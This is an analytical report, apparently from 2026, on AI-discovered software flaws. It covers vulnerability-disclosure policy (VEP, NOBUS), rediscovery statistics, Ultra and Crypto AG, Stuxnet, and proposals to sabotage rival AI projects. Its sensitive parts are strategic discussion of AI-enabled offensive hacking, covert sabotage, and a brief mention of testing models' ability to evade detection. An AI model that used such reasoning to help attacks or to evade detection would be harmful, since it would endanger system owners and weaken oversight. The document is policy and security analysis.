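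After PHP2Shell and Binance, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent period, and that some AI safety researchers deserved more credit for having described one. Some critics had replied that nobody in the field predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered by quoting the April warnings, and Wiblin's, at least, is hard to read as anything but a prediction of one.

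So far, events fit Lambert's "acceleration" better than Wiblin's "disaster". In the first 99 days after the GLM-5.3 weights became public, up to December 5, thieves and spies did serious harm, but public services did not suffer a lasting collapse. GLM-5.3 does not appear in the accounts of these attacks. The thieves who stole from Binance relied heavily on tricking employees, a method North Korean hackers had long used successfully.

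Lambert's claim about April is much less convincing, because attackers got GLM-5.3 only after defenders had used Mythos Preview for 143 days. That gave Mozilla, Microsoft and other large companies time to fix many of their worst flaws. An open release in April would have given everyone the model on the same day, and the attacker usually finishes first under those conditions in the simulation by Landolt and colleagues. The head start helped volunteer projects less. They had still not patched most of the flaws Anthropic reported, so an April release might not have been much worse for them.

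Sygnia had to turn away victims who asked for help, so Lambert was too generous in taking the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working.

### Break-ins that nobody has found yet

Ninety-nine days is a short time to judge a model's effects. The Binance operation alone took months, and Dream's attacker left a way back into 22 firewalls but had not yet used it. Suppose investigators find half of all undiscovered break-ins every two months (an invented rate). By December 5, they would have found only about 40% of those that happened on the day PHP released its fix.

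More searching, by contrast, raises the count. After October, companies had good reason to inspect their systems closely, and an inspection can turn up old intrusions as well as new ones. If defenders used to notice 30% of break-ins and now notice 45%, the recorded number would rise by half with no increase in attacks. Over the next few months, dating each break-in by when the attacker got in, rather than when somebody noticed, would help separate the two effects.

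Investigators will also have trouble telling which attackers used open-weight models, because people who run a model privately leave no logs with its developer. CSIS adds that AI-written code removes many of the personal habits that analysts use to recognize a group. The lack of known attacks with GLM-5.3 is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, as quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). The agency also expects that by 2028 attackers will worry less about losing access to a system, because that access will be easy to replace. Axelrod and Iliev's model gives the same result when an owner can easily replace a lost exploit.

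Governments with the best models may be the hardest attackers to observe. The Next Web, citing TechTimes, reports that Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the NSA, the American electronic spying agency, to adapt Mythos for its operations. Sources told TechTimes that the operations could include attacks on networks in China and Iran. If the NSA has succeeded in such attacks, they are probably still secret, so the figures above would not include them.

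## Government rules for keeping or disclosing flaws, and the data behind "nobody but us"

An intelligence agency that searches popular software with a frontier AI model will find flaws in programs its own country also uses. Under the "nobody but us" (NOBUS) doctrine, American officials may keep such a flaw secret if no adversary is likely to find or use it.

### What "nobody but us" depends on

Buchanan explains in the 2017 essay *Nobody But Us* that spies used to attack and protect different machines. Today, a foreign ministry and an American hospital may run the same version of Windows, so a flaw that lets the National Security Agency (NSA) into the ministry's computers also leaves the hospital's open to attack.

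Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained the "nobody but us" doctrine with a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit. He thought the NSA had no legal or ethical duty to get such a weakness fixed, because hardly anyone else could use it. Buchanan describes a possible case. By one estimate, a computer costing several hundred million dollars could crack one widely shared prime number a year, and cracking just one would open two thirds of the world's virtual private networks. Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA has done this.

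An ordinary mistake in Windows is a much weaker basis for "nobody but us" (NOBUS) than a flaw that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit, because a rival needs only to find the mistake. A rival's AI model may well do that, though it will not provide the supercomputers.

Secret back doors can fail too. In 2008 someone, probably the NSA, changed the code in network equipment made by Juniper so that anyone who knew a certain secret could decrypt the traffic. Four years later somebody else, quite likely a foreign intelligence service, replaced that secret with its own and took over the back door. Juniper denies acting at the NSA's direction. In 2017, years before AI models could find such flaws, Buchanan concluded that the era of "nobody but us" was ending.

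### How the American process decides

The vulnerabilities equities process (VEP) is supposed to test such judgments. Its charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Suppose an NSA analyst finds the Paperbox flaw with an AI model and wants to keep it:

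1. The NSA submits the flaw to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA also runs. It describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the two sides have seven more to settle the matter.
4. If they cannot, the case goes to a board that normally meets once a month. The board tries to reach a consensus and otherwise takes a majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
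5. If the board decides to disclose, the NSA normally tells Paperbox's maintainers within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

The board has members from ten departments and offices: Defense (which includes the NSA), Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The health department has no permanent seat but can take part when a flaw concerns it.

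The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations and police work, and whether the agency has another way to reach the same target. It also considers relations with companies and other countries. The charter assigns no weights to these factors, so two boards with the same facts could reach opposite decisions. The board can also compromise, for example by publishing a workaround without revealing the flaw.

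A contested case can take about eight weeks from submission to disclosure, which was quick for a flaw that might otherwise stay secret for years. But Anthropic plans to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, so a private company could find, report and publish the same flaw before the government finishes deciding.

The most important exemption concerns agreements with foreign governments and private companies, which can restrict what the United States may disclose. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. An AI developer or a flaw broker could supply findings on similar terms. If the NSA found a flaw with a licensed model, the exemption should not apply unless the license restricted disclosure. The process also excludes misconfigured systems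 and products built without security features.

Little is public about the results of the process. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, ten of which it had first reviewed in an earlier year. Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by November 2026.

### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain's electronic spying agency, GCHQ, published its own process in 2018, which also starts from a preference for disclosure. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw, and harder cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The center's head decides the hardest cases and can refer them to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary.

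Civilian departments have less say in Britain than in the United States, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is independent of the agencies, oversees the British process. Britain exempts a flaw from review if an ally reviewed it before sharing it. Because the United States also has an exemption for partner agreements, a flaw shared between the two countries may get only one review, by officials responsible for protecting only one country's hospitals.

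China regulates companies instead. Under a rule in force since September 2021, a maker of software or network equipment in China must report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers at the Atlantic Council concluded in 2023 that some of these reports reach bodies linked to China's main civilian intelligence service. The rule only encourages independent finders to report flaws, but the ministry has penalized a company for not doing so promptly. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used Java program, and told the program's American maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months.

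Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell in the EU to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but not other flaws. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

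| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | Does a flaw found by an AI developer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (VEP) | Government agencies, to other agencies | An agency learns of a new, secret flaw | Only if an agency obtains it, subject to exemptions |
| Britain | Intelligence agencies, to an internal panel | An agency finds or receives a flaw | Only if an agency obtains it, subject to exemptions |
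| China | Product makers, to the industry ministry | The maker learns of a flaw | Yes, once the developer tells a maker that the rule covers |
| European Union | Product makers, to response teams and the EU agency | The maker learns that attackers are using a flaw | Only if attackers are using it |

These rules apply whether a person or a model found the flaw, but AI changes their effects. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a Chinese router maker that needs 30 days to fix it, the Chinese government may know about it for four weeks before any user can patch. Each additional flaw that Western AI finds in Chinese products therefore adds to what Chinese officials know.

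China's rule also forbids giving unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Z.ai can therefore warn an American maintainer about a flaw but could not easily contribute to a foreign clearing house.

The European rule gives governments far less information. It did not require reports on the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's partners found, unless somebody was exploiting them. If the maker of the firewalls that attackers broke into through PHP2Shell sold them in the EU, it would have had to report once it knew about the break-ins. Makers probably would not have to report failed attempts like those on decoy servers.

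### How long secret flaws last

Ablon and Bogart (2017) tested the doctrine in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, using rare data from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits. They call the group "BUSBY" to hide its identity. Its 207 exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and more than half used flaws that were still publicly unknown. For each flaw, they searched for evidence that anyone else had found it and made it public.

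For 127 exploits, the data showed when the group had found the flaw and whether it was still secret. These exploits had an estimated average life of 6.9 years and a median of about five. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The type of flaw, the kind of attack and the operating system did not reliably predict a long life, so an agency could not simply keep the durable flaws and disclose the others.

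They also calculated how many flaws an agency would lose if it checked its stock once a year and threw out the exposed ones. In the median year, others had found and published 5.76% of the stock. This figure does not fit the 6.9-year average life that people often quote with it. At a steady 5.76% a year, the average exploit would last about 17 years, while an average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly risk of about 13.5%.

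The difference probably comes from what each figure includes. The yearly figure counts exploits of unknown status and flaws that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting code, and the lifespan figure leaves them out. The yearly figure is also a median, so a few bad years barely affect it.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead used public records of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, from two browsers, the Android phone system and an encryption library. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw before its details became public. This happened to 10.8% of Chrome flaws, 14% of Firefox flaws and 21.9% of Android flaws. The encryption library had only two cases among 57 flaws, too few to conclude much.

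In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. After three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, while Ablon and Bogart found a rediscovery rate of less than 1% over the same period.

The two studies looked at different flaws and different finders. The private group chose flaws it could turn into reliable exploits, perhaps with unusual methods. Herr and colleagues studied flaws people had reported to the software's makers, often for a reward, and many of those people search the same popular programs with the same tools. Some may also have read about each other's work, which would make their finds less independent. But people rarely report a flaw after a fix comes out, so the records miss later finders.

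The RAND lifespan data also suggest that the studies are closer than the yearly figure of 5.76% makes them seem. A quarter of the exploits were lost in 18 months, or about 17% a year, which is well inside the range that Herr and colleagues found.

NOBUS depends most on whether an adversary has secretly found the same flaw, which neither study could measure. If a Chinese agency had found one of the group's flaws and kept it secret, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as unknown to others. Public records would not show such a find either. Both studies may therefore underestimate how often an adversary already holds a flaw that an American agency is keeping.

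### Ten times the searching

The RAND data end in 2016 and the public records in 2017, long before AI models could search large programs by themselves. Suppose AI raises the rate of rediscovery tenfold. A flaw would then be as likely to stay secret for two years as it once was for 20. If r is the old yearly chance of rediscovery, the chance that the flaw stays secret for two years would fall from (1 − r)² to (1 − r)²⁰.

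| Source of the old rate | Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance of lasting two years | Same, at ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, yearly losses | 5.76% | 89% | 31% |
| Chrome reports | 10.8% | 80% | 10% |
| RAND, average life | 13.5% | 75% | 6% |
| Android reports | 21.9% | 61% | 1% |

Even with the most favorable figure, an agency that keeps 100 flaws for two years would lose about 69 instead of 11. In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, persistence over one year would fall from 0.94 to 0.55, which favors using each flaw sooner.

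The tenfold increase is an assumption. Mozilla's sevenfold rise in security fixes makes it plausible for Firefox, but the number of fixes reflects how many flaws people find, not how often two people find the same one. For an obscure program that nobody scans, the old rates may still be about right.

The best evidence from 2026 that different models find the same flaws is PHP2Shell, a flaw that two teams found separately with models from OpenAI and Google. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 kept finding the unpublished Firefox flaw. Anyone could download that model, so a spy agency that had been keeping the flaw secret could no longer have counted on being the only one to know about it. These cases show that models' findings overlap, but not how often.

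AI may also be especially good at finding the flaws that agencies value most. Kovacs (2026) reports a Google analysis that found AI-discovered flaws were more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, which is often the main goal of an exploit. But the people running the models may have been looking for such flaws, so the pattern could partly reflect their choices.

An agency could test a NOBUS claim by running the best open-weight model on the same program. If the model finds the flaw in three of ten runs, a rival that tries five times with the same model has an 83% chance of finding it. Failing to find the flaw would be less informative, because a model with a 25% chance per run would miss it ten times in a row about 6% of the time. A better model might also arrive the following month, so the agency would have to repeat the test after every major release.

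### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The most damaging known failure of the doctrine was the theft of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. An attacker with access to one machine in a network could use it to spread quickly to others. One NSA employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite", and another said that if it got into the wrong hands, the whole Defense Department would be vulnerable.

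The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for five years without telling Microsoft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA documents and tools. Someone, probably the NSA, then warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, hackers built it into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked users out of their files and demanded payment. It infected hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue.

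It may have been reasonable to bet that others would not find the same flaws. At a rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year, a flaw has a 74% chance of going five years without being found by someone else. But that figure leaves out the risk of theft, and a thief can take a whole collection of exploits at once. Suppose an agency holds 50 exploits and has a 2% chance of a theft each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 18%, no matter how rarely others find the same flaws. Keeping ten exploits instead of 50 would not make a theft less likely, but the thief would get far fewer exploits.

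If the NSA had reported the flaw in the first year, most machines would probably have had the patch long before 2017. The warning it apparently gave let careful organizations patch in time, but it came too late for many hospitals. One employee called the intelligence from the flaw "unreal", but Buchanan points out that outsiders cannot judge whether the secrecy was worth it without knowing what the NSA learned.

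### How many flaws to keep

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the VEP charter, argued that the government needs to keep some software flaws secret so it can pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Joyce had previously led the NSA's hacking unit, so he knew how useful secret flaws could be, but he also had a professional interest in keeping them. His argument is strongest when the targets are themselves hackers. An agency inside a hostile group's network may learn of an attack in time to warn the victims, and patching one flaw could not provide that warning.

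Ablon and Bogart give another argument for keeping flaws secret. Fixing one protects users only slightly if flaws are plentiful, and an adversary is unlikely to find the same one if flaws are scarce and hard to find. This argument is weaker if rivals run similar models that tend to find the same flaws first.

Herr told CyberScoop that high rediscovery rates should lead the government to keep fewer flaws or examine each one more strictly. In the July 2017 version of their study, Herr and colleagues estimated that flaws the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, but they dropped the estimate from the October revision. Nobody outside the government knows enough about its stock of flaws to make such an estimate confidently.

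Some stored exploits also bring no benefit. One team told Ablon and Bogart that only about half of its exploits went to customers, while another said 99% did. An unused exploit can still leak, and the flaw it targets still leaves the public exposed.

AI also strengthens the case for a small stock because it lets an agency replace the flaws it discloses. Ablon and Bogart found that the private group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and a frontier model can now sometimes do it within hours. Because AI makes searching easier, an agency can also look for flaws in software that only its target uses. Buchanan notes that such flaws are more acceptable to exploit because keeping them secret puts few Americans at risk. A government with the best models could therefore disclose most flaws in shared software and still spy effectively, though it would have more trouble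 with a target that uses only well-patched common products.

In September 2026 Daniel was still calling for changes to the process for keeping flaws, which suggests that the 2017 rules remained largely in force. SC Media reports that the administration had not explained how Gold Eagle, the White House clearing house set up under an executive order on AI, would work with the cybersecurity agency's existing programs. Defenders will also want to know whether the Defense Department could use a flaw that a company submitted to Gold Eagle for repair.

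The number of flaws may force a change anyway. If agencies submitted 1,000 flaws a month and the board spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 167 hours of meetings a month, roughly a full-time job for every member. It would be more practical to disclose flaws automatically after a short deadline and hold a hearing only when an agency asked to keep one. The board could then spend its time on the few cases where secrecy might be worth the risk, and reconsider them whenever a new open-weight model came out instead of once a year.

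## Historical cases of secret code-breaking: Ultra and Crypto AG

Two of the best-documented secret leads come from code-breaking. In the Ultra case, Britain and its allies read German military messages for most of the Second World War. In the other, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to other governments, from 1970. This let them read those governments' messages for decades. Both leads lasted much longer than the few months an open-weight model now takes to catch up with a frontier model.

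### How Bletchley Park kept reading Enigma

The German forces enciphered many of their radio messages with Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter through a set of rotating wheels. The receiver needed an Enigma set up in the same way. Different parts of the forces used different series of settings, called keys, and usually changed the settings every day. The British code-breakers at Bletchley Park therefore had to keep working out the settings for each key. Ultra was the codename for intelligence from Enigma and other important enemy ciphers.

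German habits made this easier. If an operator sent a weather report every morning in the same words, the code-breakers could guess part of the original text. Machines called bombes then searched for settings that would turn the guess into the letters the operator had sent. In spring 1941 the Royal Navy also seized codebooks and lists of settings from German weather ships and a U-boat (submarine), which let Bletchley break the naval version of Enigma. The work needed more and more people, and History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra* puts the staff at about 120 in 1939 and nearly 7,000 by the start of 1944.

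Even so, access was intermittent. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) gives dates for many of the ciphers. Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence.

| Enemy cipher | When Bletchley could read it | What interrupted or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| U-boat Enigma | June 1941 to January 1942, then again from December 1942 | A new version of the machine |
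| Army Enigma in North Africa | September to November 1941, then again from April 1942 | Lost in December 1941; long delays until June 1942 |
| Italian shipping cipher | From the end of June 1941 | Attacks on Malta, the base for using it |
| Berlin's link to its commander in western Europe | From March 1944 | Unreadable again when the Allies landed in Normandy |

Britain could not always use the messages it decrypted. Bletchley read much of the German traffic during the Norwegian campaign of 1940, but Britain had no secure way to send the results to its commanders. In May 1942, decrypts gave a month's warning that Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, would attack at Gazala, but they did not reveal his plan, and he won. Bletchley read army messages at least a week late for the first half of that battle. The delay then fell to about a day, and Hinsley credits Ultra with keeping Rommel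 out of Cairo that summer.

The Germans had a secret lead of their own from January to June 1942, when they read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo. This added to Rommel's already better battlefield intelligence.

### The U-boat blackout of 1942

On February 1, 1942, the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor. The new rotor had 26 positions, so a search that used to take 20 minutes would take nearly nine hours. Bletchley could no longer read the messages. The Germans had added the rotor as a precaution, without discovering that Britain was reading their messages. Programmers can likewise remove a secret software flaw by accident when they rewrite old code.

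The damage from the blackout is clearer in the autumn of 1942, when U-boats returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes and Allied losses rose sharply, than in the first months of the year. Chaisson notes that the blackout came at a terrible time, since U-boats sank 216 merchant ships off the American East Coast from January to March. But that campaign had begun two weeks before the blackout, and American ships at first sailed without convoys, so decrypts could have done less to protect them.

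In October 1942, British sailors boarded a sinking U-boat in the Mediterranean and got its codebooks out before two of the sailors drowned. The books covered short weather reports, which U-boats sent with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, so that the Enigma machine worked like the old three-rotor model. The captured books allowed Bletchley to start reading U-boat messages again on December 13, ending a blackout of more than ten months.

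### Cover stories, and what happened at Coventry

Britain had to use Ultra without revealing it. Before attacking a supply ship that decrypts had located, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane for the crew to see, so that the Germans would blame the plane. Early Ultra reports credited the information to an invented spy called Boniface. The Germans investigated suspicious losses several times, but blamed traitors, radar or direction-finding equipment and concluded that Enigma was safe.

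But an enemy can respond to its losses without learning their cause. In late 1941, with help from Italian decrypts, British forces went from sinking 20% of Rommel's supply ships to sinking 50%. Germany responded by sending more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean and neutralizing Malta, the island the British had been attacking from. Bletchley could still read the Italian messages, but British forces could do little with them.

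Churchill did not knowingly sacrifice Coventry to protect Ultra when German bombers attacked the city on November 14, 1940. Decrypts had pointed to a large raid without clearly identifying the target, and he went back to London that evening because he expected the bombers there. The popular story that he knew the target from Ultra spread with F. W. Winterbotham's 1974 memoir. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* credits Winterbotham and one other writer with starting the public revelations about Ultra. Hinsley finds "no substance" in claims that Ultra was of any use at all during the Blitz.

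### How much difference Ultra made

The best evidence of a large effect comes from the Atlantic in the second half of 1941, when the Admiralty used decrypts to steer convoys around the U-boats. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month to 120,000. Hinsley cites a calculation that this rerouting saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships. The fall in sinkings accounts for just under a million tons of that over six months. The rest depends on the reasonable assumption that a growing U-boat fleet would otherwise have sunk more.

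By March 1943 there were so many U-boats that convoys could no longer avoid them, even though Bletchley was reading their messages again. Allied escorts attacked with better radar, more aircraft and small carriers, and drove the U-boats from the North Atlantic by May. Hinsley thinks Ultra made these weapons much more effective but could not have replaced them. At Alamein in October 1942, Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft mattered more than its intelligence.

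Hinsley argues that the Allies would have won the war without Ultra, but that the loss of Egypt and heavier losses at sea would have delayed the Normandy landings from 1944 to 1946. According to the British Academy, he believed that Ultra shortened the war by at least one year and perhaps two.

That estimate is much less certain than the shipping figures. Hinsley asks what the Allies would have decided about the atomic bomb in a longer war, but does not answer. The United States had a bomb by the summer of 1945, so the war in Europe might have ended before any landing in 1946. The Soviet army might also have reached Berlin without a second front.

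Others distrust the enthusiasm for Bletchley. A 1984 *Spectator* review of the official history described a "great yearning" to believe that one person's ingenuity could decide a war, and warned that even the official historians had only fragmentary records. Dobson (2020), in *Operation Rubicon*, finds the popular celebration of Bletchley increasingly sentimental and points out that German and Italian code-breakers also had important successes. Neither gives an alternative estimate of how long the war would have lasted without Ultra.

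### The company that sold rigged cipher machines

Crypto AG was a Swiss company founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin. In the 1950s, Hagelin informally agreed with William Friedman, a leading American code-breaker, to sell weaker cipher machines to certain countries and to give the United States the first chance to buy the company when he retired. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in equal shares, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*.

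Researchers at the University of Warwick report that Crypto AG sold machines to more than 60 countries, including Argentina, Egypt, India, Iran and Libya. It made strong machines for a few customers and weak ones for the rest. The weak machines still scrambled messages, but someone who knew how they worked could break the encryption with a realistic amount of effort. Even Italy and Greece, both NATO allies, were targets. Dobson writes that only Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were immune.

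The Soviet Union and China were never customers, so the operation gave the CIA little direct access to its most important rivals. It was most useful against countries that could not build good cipher machines themselves and trusted a neutral Swiss supplier.

The machines let American officials read Egyptian messages during the 1978 Camp David peace talks between Egypt and Israel. According to an article kept by the National Security Archive, they also let officials learn what Iran's leaders were saying during the hostage crisis that began in 1979 and read more than 19,000 messages during the Iran-Iraq War. The CIA could also follow Operation Condor, in which South American dictatorships worked together to kidnap and kill their opponents, but this did not stop the killings.

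During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States passed Argentine messages to Britain. Information Security News reports that Dutch code-breakers also helped Britain read Argentine codes. When Argentina came to suspect its Crypto AG machines, the company sent its expert Kjell-Ove Widman to Buenos Aires. Widman said that the Americans had cracked only an outdated voice scrambler and that Argentina's main machine was "unbreakable". "The bluff worked", according to the CIA's history of the operation, quoted in the Buenos Aires Times, and Argentina kept buying the company's machines.

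### Warnings that did not end the operation

Others had heard or raised suspicions before Argentina did. In 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines meant for export. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, describes the slow investigation that followed. In 1979 the army's signals office recommended examining a machine that the company had sold abroad, but it could not get one until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, because it had found only that the circuits did not match the manual.

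The most serious threat came from Iran, which arrested the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Bühler had not known who owned Crypto AG. The company dismissed him soon after his return, and journalists began to investigate. In 1994 the Swiss police questioned him again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any alleged tampering. The police traced the ownership to a foundation in Liechtenstein with West German money behind it, but never identified the real owners.

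Swiss intelligence had known since the autumn of 1993 that the CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence involvement. It wanted to break the company's weak machines itself and was collecting technical details and customer lists. It later got the information it needed with American consent, and it also used what it learned to look for weaknesses in Switzerland's own equipment. For more than two decades, no Swiss defense minister heard about any of this.

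The BND left the operation around the end of 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA continued alone and sold the company's assets in 2018, The Daily Beast reports. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television revealed the operation, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). They had obtained a classified CIA history that calls the operation the "intelligence coup of the century", which is the CIA's assessment of its own work. GPDel obtained the same history and had no doubt that it was authentic, but found mistakes in its details about Switzerland.

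### Why the two leads lasted

The victims in both cases had reasons to suspect their codes were being read, but none was conclusive, because a lost ship or a failed negotiation has many possible causes. Even the Swiss signals office, which had a suspect machine to examine, could not tell whether the machine had been deliberately weakened or its manual was just badly written.

Switching was also difficult. Germany had tens of thousands of Enigmas spread across a continent and at sea, and could hardly replace them all during a war. A government that distrusted Crypto AG could buy elsewhere, but Dobson reports that the BND, the CIA's partner, also controlled several German makers of encryption equipment. The BND might therefore still have read that government's messages after it paid for new machines.

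The governments that could secretly read others' messages usually limited how they used them. In 1986, however, President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, which gave Crypto AG's other customers a reason to worry. The operation survived, probably because most of these customers had no evidence that their own machines were compromised and no obviously better supplier.

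Bletchley and the owners of Crypto AG also had to keep working to maintain their advantage. Bletchley recovered from the introduction of Enigma's fourth rotor because it had the staff, machines and captured books to start again. GPDel notes that knowledge of the weak Swiss machines could quickly lose its value as encryption methods changed. Owning the company helped the CIA because the agency could influence the next model before anyone bought it.

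### How AI-found flaws differ

Bletchley only listened to radio signals, which left no trace on the sender's machine. An exploit has to run on the victim's computer, where defenders may notice it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose listening has a 1% chance of being discovered each month and using an exploit has a 10% chance. After a year, the listener would have an 89% chance of remaining undiscovered and the hacker 28%. That difference raises the value of stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's timing model.

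An exploit can also let an attacker do more than read messages, such as change a computer's data or shut it down. Codebreaking let the British read a U-boat's orders, but they still needed ships and aircraft to stop it.

To copy Bletchley's methods, Germany would have needed similar machines, thousands of trained people and a way to learn that the work was possible. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download and run GLM-5.3.

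The Crypto AG secret spread mostly among people who gained from keeping it. The CIA history says that as many as five or six foreign countries may have been reading the customers' messages. By contrast, many people who find software flaws want to report them, for a reward, for the credit or to protect users. If six services know a secret and each has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, the yearly risk of exposure is about 6%. For a flaw known to six independent researchers, each with a 10% chance per year of exposing it, the risk is about 47%.

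Far more people can look for a given software flaw than could look for a weakness in a cipher machine. The Swiss signals office waited three years for one suspect machine, while anyone can download the source code of Firefox today.

The owners of Crypto AG could also choose who got the weak machines, and British forces did not use Enigma. By contrast, a flaw in Windows is in everyone's copy, including the finder's.

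Software is usually easier to fix than Enigma was, because Germany would have had to send new equipment to every unit. The closest parallel to Enigma is an old hospital scanner that no longer gets updates.

Like Bletchley's codebreakers, the owner of a frontier model can look for a new flaw after losing an old one. But AI developers advertise the ability that Bletchley hid. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave every government a reason to inspect its own systems. A developer that kept a stronger model entirely secret would be more like Bletchley, but it would have to stop its employees from talking. Axios was already reporting in November on the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

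## Cyber sabotage of rival AI projects: the Stuxnet record and the strategic arguments

A government with a temporary lead in hacking could use it to damage a rival's AI projects. If the rival fell further behind, the government would keep its lead in AI for longer, and probably its lead in hacking too. The best-documented attempt to slow a strategic program by hacking is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant.

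### What Stuxnet achieved

Iran used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes, to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb. Segal's *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* describes the aim of the attack as damaging the centrifuges to slow the nuclear program. Stuxnet changed their speed while operators saw normal readings, so the breakdowns looked like ordinary faults. Morton's history of the case places Stuxnet within a secret American campaign called Olympic Games.

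Iran is usually estimated to have lost about 1,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting advanced AI development, puts the loss at about 11% of the centrifuges the attack could have reached. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear program at 18 months to two years, but skeptics pointed out that enrichment had recovered.

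The broken machines alone cannot explain a delay that long. If Iran had lost 11% of its capacity for a whole year, it would have lost about 40 days of output. The rest of any delay must have come from the time engineers spent looking for the fault, or from expansion that Iran put off, and outsiders cannot easily measure either.

Stuxnet also spread between vulnerable computers far beyond Natanz, and security researchers discovered it in the summer of 2010. Software makers could then fix the flaws it used, and Iran knew what to look for. *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons* (Singer, 2015) describes the part Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, played in the discovery.

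Stuxnet was so complicated to build that the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in 2013 that cyber weapons slightly favor strong states and that defense is easier than people think. Many people had expected such weapons to help weak states against strong ones, and an American homeland security official told Congress that Stuxnet was a "game changer". Lindsay also thought that governments find cyber options most attractive when deterrence is working, because they want to do some harm without starting a war.

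Others rated cyber weapons more highly. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) treated the attack as a further step in a military practice dating from the 1990s. Lucas Kello, who had written of a "cyber revolution", debated Lindsay in *A Cyber Disagreement*.

AI has weakened part of Lindsay's argument by making exploits much quicker to build. But Stuxnet's planners also had to understand one particular plant and stay hidden inside it. AI has improved less at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on Irregular's evasion tests.

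### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a theory of deterrence centered on sabotage. They argue that no great power would let a rival alone build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. A power facing this threat would sabotage the rival's project first, beginning with cyberattacks and other covert means. If each side expects this, neither should bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

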